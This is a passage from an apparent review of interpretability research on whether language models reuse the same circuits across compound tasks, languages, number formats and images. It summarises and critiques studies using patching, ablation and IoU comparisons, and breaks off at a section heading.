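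### Why a working union may not show composition

Echoing a string is not a composition of repeating and reversing it, even though the repeat and reverse circuits can echo when combined and neither can alone. Repeating doubles the length of a string and reversing leaves it unchanged, so no sequence of the two can turn four symbols into five. Similarly, the union of the swap and reverse circuits performed shift correctly 33% of the time, although no sequence of swaps and reversals turns A B C D into B C D A.

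A simpler explanation is that the model could already echo strings, which it does correctly 99.9% of the time. Testing a circuit involves switching off most of the model, and testing a union switches off less of it. Going by the published sizes and overlap, the union of repeat and reverse contains about 28% of the model's neurons, nearly twice as many as the echo circuit. Adding more and more neurons to the repeat circuit would eventually restore the whole model, including its ability to echo. A useful control would be to add as many random neurons to the repeat circuit as the reverse circuit contributes.

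Replacing neurons with their averages may also hide part of the mechanism. Each prompt begins with the name of an operation. A neuron that responds to the word "repeat" should have a similar value on all repeat prompts, so replacing it with its average has little effect and the mask can leave it out. The resulting circuit would then process every prompt as a request to repeat. The copy circuit does something like this on swap prompts. Its output is fairly close to the full model's overall (0.64 out of 1), but not on the symbols that swapping should change (0.01). Adding neurons from a second circuit might make the output depend on the instruction again. This can't explain why the union became so bad at reversing strings, so the circuits probably also interfere with each other.

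Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *CircuitTree*, found interference when they combined circuits in HuBERT, a speech-processing model. Each of their 39 circuits detects one English vowel or consonant. A simple union of two vowel circuits was much worse at telling the vowels apart than the two circuits run separately. Some circuits had 2% to 3% of the weights and others 15% to 20%, so the larger circuit tended to dominate. Even when two circuits were similar in size, a weight necessary for one could disrupt the other.

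They therefore rescaled the circuits and merged them piece by piece, accepting a merge only if every circuit still worked almost as well as before. Together, the merged circuits correctly identified 64.8% of syllables made of one vowel and one consonant, compared with 66.0% for separate circuits. This shows that many circuits can share weights with little loss of accuracy if researchers choose carefully what to merge. But the researchers' program, not the model, combined the sounds into syllables, using the output of another circuit that determined whether the vowel or the consonant came first.

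A circuit can also resemble the union of two tasks' circuits even when the model never has to combine the tasks. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) examines circuits found on a mixture of prompts from two tasks, where each prompt required only one of them. Between 88% and 99% of each circuit's edges also belonged to the circuit for at least one of the tasks.

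Changing the intermediate result would give better evidence. Suppose researchers replace the model's internal representation of "authentic" with its representation of "cheap". If the answer changes from "auténtico" to "barato", the second step must be using the output of the first.

### Two-step tasks in pretrained language models

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared the union of two circuits with the circuit for a compound task, two-step arithmetic such as (61 − 45) × 45. The union combined a circuit for addition and subtraction with one for multiplication and division. Of the 100 highest-scoring edges in the union, 69 were also among the top 100 for the compound task. The two top-1,000 lists shared 470 edges.

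They concluded that the union approximates the compound circuit. As a control, they compared the two single-step circuits and found 51 shared edges in the top 100 and 357 in the top 1,000. The compound circuit is therefore more like the union than the two parts are like each other. This test is weak because it doesn't compare the compound circuit with each part alone. If the multiplication circuit also shared 69 of its top 100 edges with the compound circuit, adding the other circuit would not have increased the overlap. More than half of the compound circuit's top 1,000 edges are also missing from the union's top 1,000.

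The union was still useful for guiding fine-tuning (further training on a particular task). Before fine-tuning, the model solved only 0.9% of the two-step problems. Wang, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned it with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices in each layer. They gave larger matrices to the five layers where a circuit's edges changed most during fine-tuning. Accuracy reached 67.2% when they chose the layers using the compound circuit, 65.5% with the union and 62.3% with random layers. The union therefore gave about two thirds of the compound circuit's improvement over random layers. But two circuits can lead to the same choice of layers without sharing many edges, so this result is weak evidence about how the model does the arithmetic.

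Models seem to calculate an intermediate result for some compound tasks but not others. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave models ten examples of a two-step task followed by a new question. They looked for the intermediate result with the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at each layer into predicted words, as if that layer were the last. They studied only questions where the model could do both the separate steps and the whole task.

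When the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the English opposite clearly appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. When the model gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never appeared. The signal for an intermediate result was either strong or almost absent in 82% of individual questions.

The model more often skipped the intermediate step on tasks where adding the same vector to its representation of any question gave roughly its representation of the answer. How well this worked for a task accounted for 65% of the variation in how strongly the intermediate result appeared. The model can therefore do a two-step task in one step, and its circuit for that task need not include the circuits for both steps.

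The logit lens could miss a director's name that the model represents in another form. But Khandelwal and Pavlick reached similar conclusions with a second decoding method and by intervening on the intermediate results. The model's accuracy also depended only weakly on whether the intermediate result was visible, so the direct route isn't simply a sign of failure.

Models can also perform both steps separately and still fail to combine them. Khandelwal and Pavlick call the share of such failures the compositionality gap, a term from earlier work. Across four tasks that required an immediate answer, the gap fell from 72% to 39% as Llama 3 models grew from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes one reason for the failures that earlier studies had found: the model often retrieves the intermediate fact but doesn't use it in later layers. A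 union of circuits may therefore contain the components for both steps but lack a working connection between them.

### When the model writes out its steps

A model that reasons in writing can reuse the same components for each step, because everything it writes becomes input for the next pass through its layers. *How to think step-by-step* (Dutta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) studied this in Llama-2 7B with made-up categories, so that the model couldn't rely on facts learned in training. In a typical question, tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, and the model has to work out whether Max is bright. It answers with a chain of short statements, including that Max is a tumpus.

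The researchers divided the writing of this chain into ten subtasks. Five involve choosing what to write about next, three involve copying a statement from the question, and two involve inferring a new statement. Heads selected using inference alone were enough for all ten, without a separate circuit for each kind. When the researchers replaced the other heads' outputs with averages, the model kept between 88% and 100% of its original accuracy on each subtask, and more than 90% on nine of them.

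Dutta and colleagues suggest that inferring a statement already requires choosing and copying, so the heads for inference include those for the simpler tasks. That would fit the weaker version of the hypothesis. But the selected sets contain between 361 and 549 of the model's 1,024 heads, enough to include many that are useful for almost any text. The researchers also adjusted the selection for each subtask to keep accuracy near 90%, so the high accuracy is partly a result of the procedure. And they kept heads with unusually low scores for inference as well as high ones, because removing either kind did more damage than removing heads with scores in the middle.

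Dutta and colleagues also found more specific evidence of reuse when they looked for the heads that write the answer directly into the final position. Two copying subtasks shared some of the strongest of these heads, three of the choosing subtasks shared another set, and both inference subtasks shared a third. The model therefore seems to reuse some heads whenever it repeats a kind of step.

But several attention heads in the model produced the same answer in parallel, some taking it from the question, some from what the model had just written, and some from the worked examples earlier in the prompt. Some of these routes bypassed the previous step, even though each step in the written reasoning appears to use the result of the one before.

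The results for copying are also less certain because Dutta and colleagues identified copying heads only by how much attention they gave to the right token. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tests this kind of inference on four compound tasks in three models with about a billion parameters. It ablates heads that show the expected attention pattern and compares the damage with that from ablating random heads. Some of the selected heads helped cause the behavior, but others were only correlated with it or worked against it.

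### Separate parts without reuse

Research on smaller networks gives reason to expect little reuse. A network built from reusable parts should use different weights for different operations and the same weights each time it performs the same one. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) distinguished these two properties in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*. They found subnetworks by training on/off masks over individual weights, which are finer units than the neurons Mondorf and colleagues used.

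The networks had the first property to some extent. In networks that could both add and multiply, the two operations shared fewer weights in the middle layers than near the input and output, where both operations used the same units.

To test the second property, Csordás and colleagues trained networks on four numbers, a, b, c and d, to calculate a + b and c + d. Each sum had its own input and output units. The networks learned separate weights for the two sums, although they could have used fewer weights by sending both pairs of numbers through the same adder. When the researchers removed the weights for the first sum from a feedforward network, accuracy on that sum fell to 20%, but accuracy on the second stayed at 94%. In a recurrent network, which applies the same weights repeatedly and so can reuse them more easily, the figures were 2% and 100%.

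Csordás and colleagues think the difficulty lies in routing. To reuse an adder, a network has to convert numbers from different places to the same form, send them to the adder and direct the results to different outputs. Learning addition twice may be easier. Attention could make routing easier, but a small transformer they tested on another task also failed to reuse general rules.

That task, SCAN, is to turn commands such as "jump twice" into actions (JUMP JUMP). The researchers first trained networks on the full range of commands. They then found the weights needed for a smaller set, which included "jump" alone and other verbs with words such as "twice", but left out all longer commands containing "jump". If a network had a general rule for "twice", those weights should have been enough for "jump twice". With only those weights, accuracy on the missing combinations dropped sharply, so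 the networks must have relied partly on weights specific to those combinations.

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) studied a different question, whether a network trained only on a compound task has separate parts for its subtasks, and reached a more positive conclusion. In one example, three of four pictures show a shape that is both inside another and touching it, and the network has to pick the fourth. If it checks the two conditions separately, one subnetwork should be able to detect whether a shape is inside another but not whether the shapes touch. Removing that subnetwork should impair the first ability more than the second.

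They found this pattern in many of their networks, including image models and BERT-Small, a small language model that they tested on grammatical agreement. But in a task that combined contact with the number of shapes, the network had a distinct part for contact, while its processing of number was more spread out. In three cases, the results did not differ significantly from those for a network with random weights. Pretraining made the separation more consistent in BERT-Small but not in the image models.

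Csordás and colleagues tested whether weights for some SCAN commands also worked for others. Lepori and colleagues argue that Csordás and colleagues should have looked for a subnetwork that performs a general operation such as "twice". The two sets of results are compatible, because a network can keep different operations separate and also learn the same operation more than once.

The picture task is also easier to divide than f(g(x)). The network can check in parallel whether one shape is inside the other and whether the two touch, then combine the answers. Neither check depends on the other's result, so the task avoids the routing problem that Csordás and colleagues identified. Lepori and colleagues also never trained the networks on either condition alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model that already had a circuit for one condition would reuse it in the compound task.

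## Does the same task use the same circuit in different languages?

The networks that Csordás and colleagues studied learned addition twice when the numbers arrived at different inputs. A multilingual language model could similarly learn one circuit for a task in English and another for the same task in Chinese. The two languages share few tokens, so the text itself doesn't force the model to use the same components for both.

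### Indirect objects in English and Chinese

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Same but Different*, tested this with IOI in English and Chinese, because the task works in much the same way in both. They had the sentences and names translated into Chinese and gave both versions to BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model. It rated the right name higher than the wrong one on every English prompt and on 95% of the Chinese ones.

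They first ran 50 prompts in each language and recorded how often each attention head made a large contribution to the residual stream. These frequencies correlated more strongly between the English and Chinese versions of IOI (0.72) than between English IOI and an English task about verb tenses (0.48).

These correlations aren't comparable with IoU, because they cover every head in the model and count heads that are inactive in both tasks as agreement. Some of the 0.72 correlation probably also comes from heads that the model uses for almost any text. Zhang and colleagues noticed that many of the heads shared by English IOI and the tense task were also active in Chinese IOI.

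Path patching gave more specific evidence, because it measures only the effect of the difference between two similar prompts. The English and Chinese circuits contained most of the same heads in the same roles. The heads that detect the repeated name in English also do so in Chinese, and most of the mover heads copy names in both languages.

### Models trained on only one language

BLOOM learned both languages with the same weights, which could explain the overlap. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared GPT-2 small with a Chinese model of the same architecture, a distilled version of CPM. The two models learned from different text and share no weights, so their heads can be compared by role but not by position.

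The roles were largely the same in both models, which each have duplicate-token, inhibition and mover heads. This suggests that the task, together with the transformer architecture, favors this solution whatever the language. Similar roles in English and Chinese would therefore be unsurprising in BLOOM even if it had learned the two languages separately. BLOOM's use of the same individual heads for those roles in both languages is stronger evidence of sharing.

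The comparison has weaknesses. The Chinese model ranked the right name first on only 57.5% of prompts, compared with 97.5% for GPT-2. The researchers also looked for the types of heads that Wang and colleagues had already described, which made similarities easier to find than a new mechanism.

One difference between the circuits is that GPT-2 small has negative mover heads, while the Chinese model has a head that lowers the repeated name's score, which helps it answer correctly. But the negative mover head in GPT-2 Medium also lowers the repeated name's score, so this may be a difference between individual models rather than languages.

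### When only one language marks tense

English and Chinese differ more in how they express the past. After "Now I visit. Yesterday I also", an English speaker needs "visited", but a Chinese speaker can use the same verb form in both sentences, so the Chinese task amounts to repeating the verb. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2-0.5B, which is much better than BLOOM at the Chinese version, on 62 verbs in this format.

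They found three copy heads that promote the verb from the first sentence, along with its other forms and related words. Two other heads promote past-tense verbs in general and were frequently active only in English. The table shows the effect of removing each group of heads, and of removing the MLP blocks in the last few layers.

| Part removed | Effect in English | Effect in Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
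| Copy heads | Past-tense verbs fell 142 places in the ranking and present-tense verbs fell 221 | Verbs fell 202 places |
| Past-tense heads | The right verb hardly moved, but its present-tense form rose 83 places | The right verb rose 5 places |
| Late MLP blocks | The right verb came first on 18% of prompts, down from 58% | The right verb came first on 24% of prompts, down from about 25% |

In English, the model preferred the past form to the present one 97% of the time, but only 47% of the time without the late MLP blocks, which is about the level of guessing. Forms of the right verb were still among its top predictions. The attention heads apparently bring the verb to the end of the prompt in both languages, and the late MLP blocks then supply the English ending. The division isn't perfect, since the two past-tense heads also belong to the English part.

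The Chinese score started low, so it had less room to fall. But removing the copy heads clearly harmed the Chinese predictions, which makes the lack of clear harm from removing the MLP blocks more meaningful. A larger gap in the evidence is that the researchers could run path patching only in English, because the method needs two competing answers and Chinese has only one verb form here. They might therefore have missed heads that only the Chinese task needs.

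### A signal for singular and plural

A head used in two languages could still carry different information in each. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) tested for this in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, using subject–verb agreement in English and Spanish. They ran Gemma 2B, an open model from Google, on sentences in which another clause separates the subject from its verb.

Activation patching pointed to much the same components in both languages. Head 13.7 writes information about the subject to the final position, and MLP blocks from layer 13 onwards use it to choose the verb form. In each language, the direction along which the head's output varies most separated singular subjects from plural ones. A single neuron in MLP block 13 reads this signal and promotes words such as "are" and "were" when its activation is positive, and "is" and "has" when it is negative.

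Next, they added the direction they had found in English to the head's output on Spanish sentences with singular subjects, which made the model prefer the plural verb. Subtracting the direction on sentences with plural subjects made it prefer the singular verb, and the model's other top predictions stayed mostly the same. The head must therefore represent number similarly enough in both languages for later parts of the model to use the English signal in Spanish.

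The rest of the circuit differs somewhat. MLP block 17 contributes considerably more in Spanish than in English. The neuron in block 13 doesn't track number for every verb, because its negative activations also promote the Spanish plural "continúan". Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a similar head in two other Gemma models. In one, Gemma 2 2B, the English direction reversed the model's preference in Spanish sentences with plural subjects but only weakened it in those with singular subjects.

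*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports that changing sparse autoencoder features for grammatical number can make a model predict plural verbs in several languages.

In the broadest comparison, *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) tested 29 languages in six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They used prompts like "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", translated into each language. They patched every attention head to measure the size of its effect, then correlated these effects across heads for every pair of languages within a model. Among the 24 languages that change the verb to match its subject, the correlation averaged 0.59 but varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.32.

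The languages that conjugate verbs to match the subject were less similar to Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, which don't. English is in between because it adds an ending only in the third-person singular. In all six models, English resembled the other conjugating languages more closely on comparisons that involved this form than on those that didn't. Both sets of comparisons use English, so its vocabulary and script can't explain the difference. This fits the finding from English and Chinese tenses that models share parts when the languages require the same operation.

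Another possible explanation is that when a verb doesn't change, the clean and corrupted prompts have the same correct answer, so patching may have only small effects. Maps of small effects contain more noise, which lowers correlations even if the circuits are the same.

Gidi and colleagues also compared how shared heads divide their attention among the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else. The similarity between languages averaged 0.93. But high similarity is easy to reach with only three categories when "everything else" receives most of the attention. Even the average profiles for conjugating and non-conjugating languages, which the study treats as clearly different, have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

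### One antonym question in several languages

Finer units let researchers separate what a task requires from the language of the prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. It used attribution graphs, which show the features behind one prediction and how strongly they affect each other. To make these graphs, researchers first train a substitute for the model's MLP blocks that approximates their computation using more interpretable features.

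The graphs for the three languages were similar. Early features represented smallness, and features in the middle layers represented the request for an antonym. Together they activated features for largeness. Separate features tracked the language, for example by responding to an opening quotation mark in French text, and helped produce the word for "large" in that language.

The researchers could change each part separately. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the original prompt. When they replaced the smallness features with heat features, it gave the opposite of "hot", also in the right language. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. But the researchers had to make the synonym features six times as strong as normal, which suggests that the graph captures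 only part of the mechanism.

How much the circuits overlap depends on whether one counts active features or influential ones. Of the 27 features in the multilingual parts of the graphs, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three graphs after the researchers removed the less influential features. Both counts leave out the language-specific features, so the IoU of the complete graphs would probably be lower. The antonym features also work partly by changing where attention heads attend. The method can't trace this effect, so the graphs omit an important connection.

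English is still something like the default output of this circuit. The multilingual features for largeness often have stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages. Those languages depend more on additional features that produce a word in a particular language.

To test whether this sharing extends beyond antonyms, the researchers recorded which features were active on paragraphs and their translations, then calculated the intersection over union (IoU) of those sets of features. Overlap was highest in the model's middle layers and low at the beginning and end. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in the smaller model.

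That comparison covers only two models, and it looks at active features, which needn't belong to the same circuit. Gidi and colleagues found that the sharing of agreement heads across languages increased with model size in some model families but hardly changed in others. Sharing tended to increase during the training of one BLOOM model, so the overlap isn't there from the start.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the antonym study in Llama 3.1 8B with six adjectives and nine languages, including Arabic and Hindi. They studied the model's neurons directly, without a substitute for the MLP blocks. They found neurons that, in any language, responded to the word in the question, such as "hot", or to the scale it belongs to, such as temperature. Hundreds of other neurons responded to particular languages, most often in the final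 layers.

They found no neuron that represented "antonym" in every prompt. The model may spread this information over many neurons or carry it in its attention heads, so the result doesn't contradict the one for Claude. But it means the shared operation is harder to locate than the shared concepts.

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages. They found that the models used very similar features across languages and that language-specific processing occurred in the later layers.

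### Shared heads with language-specific inputs

In indirect object identification (IOI), attention heads shared by several languages may still receive different information in each. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* traces which components affect a head's attention and the residual stream directions through which they do so. mGPT, a multilingual model, used many of the same components for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts, but often different directions.

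The circuits grouped first by the order of the names in the sentence and then by language, so name order made more difference than translation. Circuits also differed more between languages that were less similar in syntax (correlation 0.83) or less closely related (0.88). But the four languages make only six pairs, three between English and a Romance language and three between Romance languages, so the correlations may mostly reflect how English differs from the rest.

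Languages share more of their retrieval heads, which copy information from long texts, in some models than in others. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares five languages and reports that, in Qwen2.5-7B, 57.6% of these heads are common to all five and 13.3% are specific to one. In Phi-3.5-mini, the figures are 41.5% and 25.9%. The study associates more multilingual training with more sharing.

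*Bridge Routing Heads* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B on two-step factual questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, such as asking for the capital of a tennis player's country. At first sight, the results show almost no sharing, since the sets of language-specific heads had average IoUs of 0.017 in Llama and 0.057 in Qwen.

But before comparing these sets, the researchers excluded a general set of heads that ranked highly in all five languages. The low IoUs therefore describe only the remaining heads, and suggest that few heads serve two or three of the languages without serving all five. Removing the general heads from the model increased its prediction error 39 to 89 times as much as removing random heads.

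Kim and colleagues also found that patching MLP blocks had a similar pattern of effects across layers for every pair of languages, while patching attention blocks did not. This doesn't necessarily contradict the result from English and Chinese tenses, where attention heads did the shared work and MLP blocks did the language-specific work. A similar pattern shows only that patches matter in the same layers, not that the MLP blocks compute the same thing. The tasks also differ, since answering a question about a capital doesn't require adding a verb ending.

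### Languages with less training data

A model can have a shared circuit and still use it poorly in some languages. Kim and colleagues increased the output of the general heads on questions that a model answered correctly in English but not in another language. This corrected up to 51.7% of the failures without further training. The model evidently had the facts, but the heads contributed too weakly.

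*Bridging the Language Gap* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly traces failures in lower-resource languages, which have relatively little training text, to a shared set of attention heads that doesn't send information to the right neurons. Fine-tuning only those heads improved factual accuracy, and the improvement carried over between languages. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) also uses circuits to choose which weights to train for low-resource languages. It finds these circuits using ordinary text instead of fixed templates, which few studies of any language have done.

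Most direct comparisons of circuits cover only languages that the model handles well. Gidi and colleagues' agreement study covers 29 languages, including Albanian, Icelandic, Latvian and Urdu, but they kept a language only if a model answered enough suitable prompts correctly. Irish and Welsh didn't qualify for any model. If models use separate or makeshift circuits in their weakest languages, this filter would exclude the evidence.

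The languages tested are also less diverse than one might expect from their number. Of the 24 conjugating languages tested, 20 are Indo-European, and the more detailed studies mostly use English, Chinese and Romance languages. De Varda and colleagues likewise tested written-out sums in English, Spanish and Italian. The results for English and Chinese show that a model can reuse the same heads for unrelated languages, but how often this happens is still uncertain, particularly for tasks that require more than copying a name or choosing a verb ending.

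## Does the same task use the same circuit in words, symbols, code and pictures?

Language models that can solve 44 + 22 often can't solve "forty-four plus twenty-two". De Varda and colleagues tested whether models do better on problems written in words when they use the same neurons as they do for digits. They gave 2,000 addition and subtraction problems to 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each problem had two or three numbers and appeared in digits, English words, Spanish words and Italian words.

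### Sums in digits and in words

The circuit for each model and format is the 1% of MLP neurons with the highest attribution scores at the end of the prompt. The table shows the median accuracy, the average IoU with the same model's digit circuit, and the correlation between that IoU and accuracy across the 13 models.

| Format | Median accuracy | IoU with digit circuit | Correlation with accuracy |
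| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

Because the circuits are equal in size, an IoU of 0.145 means the English circuit shares about a quarter of its neurons with the digit circuit. The Spanish and Italian circuits share about 14% and 13%. Random circuits would share 1%, so the overlap is well above chance, but most of the neurons differ. In every model, overlap was highest for English and lowest for Italian, and so was accuracy. Kisako and colleagues, who compared edges instead of neurons, also found relatively high overlap between digits and English number words.

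These correlations don't show that sharing neurons makes a model accurate. Models see far more English than Italian in training, which could increase both overlap and accuracy. A better model may also have more overlap and higher accuracy for unrelated reasons, and 13 models from six families are too few to rule this out.

The circuits for words also mainly reflect what the models do when they fail. The typical model got 93% of the Italian problems wrong. Failure could explain the low overlap with the digit circuits, and a model might still use its digit circuit on the few Italian sums it gets right.

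De Varda and colleagues partly addressed this with samples from Llama-3.1-8B in which 80% of the answers in each format were correct. The circuit from any format helped predict which problems the model would get right in any other, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.53. Even the Italian circuit helped predict success with digits. This supports the idea that the formats use a common circuit to different degrees.

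### Predicting which sums a model gets right

The most useful predictions are about individual problems. Low loading on the digit circuit predicts failure more reliably than high loading predicts success, because a model may use the circuit and still fail for another reason, such as misreading one of the numbers.

Correct answers had significantly higher loading in 12 of the 13 models for English, 11 for Spanish and 9 for Italian. The correlations were moderate, with medians between 0.29 and 0.38.

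A simpler predictor is the entropy of the model's output, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, loading explained 11.0% of the variation in whether English answers were right, and entropy explained 11.9%. Entropy did much better in Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%) and Italian (11.1% against 6.0%). But adding loading to entropy still improved the predictions in all three languages, so loading isn't just another measure of the model's confidence.

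Loading also did at least as well as two trained probes, simple classifiers that use the model's activations to predict whether its answer will be right. The probes were trained on 2,000 problems written in digits, with known answers, while loading needed no answers. But the probes were then tested on problems written in words, so probes trained on written-out sums might have done better, though they would need labelled examples in each language.

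Attribution scores are only estimates, so De Varda and colleagues also patched the digit circuit directly. While a model read a written-out version of 44 − 22, they gave the circuit's neurons the values they had for 44 + 22 and measured how far the model's preference moved towards its answer for the addition. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, the patch tended to have more effect on problems the model could solve, and this relationship was stronger than for random neurons. The digit circuit therefore influences answers to written-out problems, but the experiment doesn't show that activating it on a failed problem would correct the answer.

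### Symbols, word problems and code

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tried to correct failed answers in this way. They compared how three Llama models do the four basic arithmetic operations in symbols, word problems and Python code. Earlier research had suggested that models do arithmetic with many neurons that each follow a simple heuristic. One neuron might respond when the answer lies in a certain range, another when it has a certain pattern of digits or leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number.

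Unlike De Varda and colleagues, they looked for circuits using only problems the model answered correctly. They ranked the neurons separately for each format and calculated the IoU of all three lists at different cut-offs. In Llama-3-8B, the IoU peaked at about 50 to 100 neurons per layer, then fell as they added more neurons. If the overlap were due to chance, it would have kept rising with circuit size. The most important neurons are therefore more widely shared than those ranked below them, and a single cut-off such as 1% can hide this.

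The shared neurons also seem to follow similar heuristics in each format. Naganna and colleagues labelled each neuron by the patterns in the problems that activated it most. For addition in Llama-3-8B, 54% of the shared neurons had exactly the same labels in all three formats, compared with about 5% by chance. For the other operations, 20% to 25% did, still far above chance. Many of the remaining neurons had some of the same labels across formats.

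Removing the shared neurons quickly damaged performance in every format, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. Keeping the shared neurons and replacing the others' activations with their averages preserved nearly all of the model's performance on addition and subtraction, once the shared set was large enough. But this test covered only MLP neurons in the second half of the model and left the attention heads and earlier layers intact. The shared neurons can therefore complete the calculation, but other parts of the model may have to find the numbers in a word problem and move them to the end of the prompt.

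The model got some calculations right in code or as word problems but wrong in symbols. Copying the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the addition and subtraction failures. It corrected 80% to 85% of the multiplication failures, while copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come mostly from wrong activity in a shared circuit rather than from use of a different one. This is compatible with the low loading that De Varda and colleagues found on failed problems. But copying the activations may have inserted the right answer without repairing the calculation. The copied activations came from layer 16 onwards, and by layer 19 a simple classifier could read the answer from the model's activations more than half the time in all three formats.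 The result is therefore strong evidence that the formats share the neurons that produce the answer, but weaker evidence that they share the steps that lead to it.

Both studies look only at neurons at the end of the prompt, where differences in wording should matter least. Comparing text with pictures makes it easier to study the earlier stages, because the model receives the same information in two very different forms.

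### The same question about a text and a picture

A vision-language model can answer questions about images. Its vision encoder divides the image into patches and turns each one into a vector. The model then converts these vectors into a form that its language model can process alongside the vectors for the words in the question. In principle, the language model could use the same circuit for an image as for a description of it.

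Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, tested this with five tasks in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. Each task came in a text version and an image version:

- counting the objects of one kind in a list or picture
- solving a sum such as 56 + 14, given as text or as a picture of the sum
- naming the color of an object from its place in a row
- recalling a fact about a person or landmark, given the name or a photograph
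- judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral

The models were more accurate with text than with images in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and task. For example, Qwen2-VL got 99.2% of the sums right when they were given as text but 67.6% when they were given as images. Both exceptions were in Pixtral, which was better at counting objects in pictures than in lists and slightly better at naming colors from pictures than from text.

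Nikankin and colleagues built circuits from attention heads and individual MLP neurons, and chose the smallest circuit that was more than 80% faithful. They recorded where in the prompt each head or neuron mattered and used this to divide every circuit into three parts. The data part processes the list, description or image, the query part processes the question, and the final part operates at the last token, where the model predicts the answer.

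They then adjusted the IoU for chance:

normalized IoU = (IoU − IoU of random circuits) ÷ (1 − IoU of random circuits).

A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and a score of 1 means identical circuits. The average was close to 0 for the data part, 0.12 for the query part and 0.38 for the final part. Overlap increases towards the answer, which fits the evidence from arithmetic that different formats share neurons at the end of the prompt. The low score for the query part is more surprising, because the question is almost the same in both versions.

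Even after the adjustment, unequal circuit sizes limit IoU. The text circuits contain 7% of the units on average and the image circuits 15%, so two circuits of those sizes could have an IoU of at most about 0.47. Much of this size difference probably comes from the data part, since an image takes up more positions than a short text, but unequal sizes may also lower the other scores somewhat.

### Swapping parts of the two circuits

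Two circuits can contain different units that do the same job. To test for this, Nikankin and colleagues replaced one part of the text circuit with the corresponding part of the image circuit and measured how well the combined circuit did the text task. They also did the reverse. They scaled the scores so that 0 was the performance with random units as the replacement and 1 was the performance of the original circuit.

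Swapping the query parts or the final parts between the circuits for lists and pictures made little difference, but swapping the data parts was about as bad as using random units. The components that process a list of objects evidently can't do the same for a picture.

Nikankin and colleagues interpret the successful swaps as a sign of redundancy. The model may have several components that can do the same job, with some scoring higher for text and others for images. The backup heads in the IOI circuit are a known example of redundancy.

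However, a few shared units could also explain the result. Suppose the query parts for text and images have ten units each and share only two, so their IoU is 2/18, or 0.11. If those two units produce nearly all of each part's effect, swapping one part for the other will change little, whatever the other eight do. IoU can't distinguish this case from redundancy, but swapping in only the unshared units would. If the circuit still worked, different units would have to be doing equivalent work.

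The swaps are still better evidence about function than the overlap is, because they directly test what the components can do. They show that query components found with images are enough for the text task when the rest of the text circuit is present, but the two sets of components may produce the result in different ways.

### When an image starts to resemble text

The circuits differ most in how they process the data, so Nikankin and colleagues examined that processing to find the cause of the lower accuracy on images. They compared each image patch with every token of the matching text at the same layer and recorded the highest cosine similarity. On average, this similarity rose slowly through the layers. By the time it was high, the model had already moved much of the information from the image to later positions in the prompt.

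They therefore tried making the later representations available sooner. They ran the model once, saved the image's activations from later layers, and ran it again with those activations inserted into earlier layers. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) introduced this method, called back-patching, for two-step questions in text, which a model may get wrong because it finishes the first step too late.

Back-patching raised accuracy on images by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about 32% of the gap with text. The gains ranged from 0.3 points for Qwen2-VL on facts to 17.8 points for Pixtral on sentiment. Back-patching also improved accuracy by 3.2 to 4.6 points on a standard set of questions about images. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because Nikankin and colleagues tried many pairs of layers and reported the best one for each model and task.

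The improvement might come from processing the same information twice. Back-patching the text prompts as a control gave smaller gains in about 79% of cases, but accuracy on text was usually higher already, so it had less room to improve. The experiment shows that changing the image's early representations can help a model answer, but it doesn't establish that this helps because the representations become more similar to text.

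### Recalling facts from a picture

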